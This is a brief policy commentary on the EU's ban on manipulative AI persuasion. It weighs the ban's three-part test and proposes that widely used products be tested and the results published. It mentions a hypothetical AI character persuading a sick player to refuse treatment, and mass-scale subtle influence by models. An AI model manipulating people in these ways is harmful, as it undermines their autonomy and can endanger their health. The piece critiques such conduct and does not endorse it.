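The EU bans AI persuasion only when it combines a bad technique, a changed decision and significant harm, which is a reasonable compromise for adults. This allows fiction and honest argument, but the ban can still cover a character who talks a sick player out of treatment. It is weakest against influence that is slight for each person but spread over millions. A ban on that influence would probably cover most literature too, so a duty to test widely used products and publish the results seems better.

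Such a duty would also remove an incentive for studios to avoid testing. A studio may try to call a harm unforeseeable if it has never run a trial, but not if it ran one and found the problem. The Commission's guidelines partly correct this, because they cover what a company could reasonably have foreseen, not just what it knew. That claim is also becoming harder to defend because so much published evidence shows that models can change people's minds.
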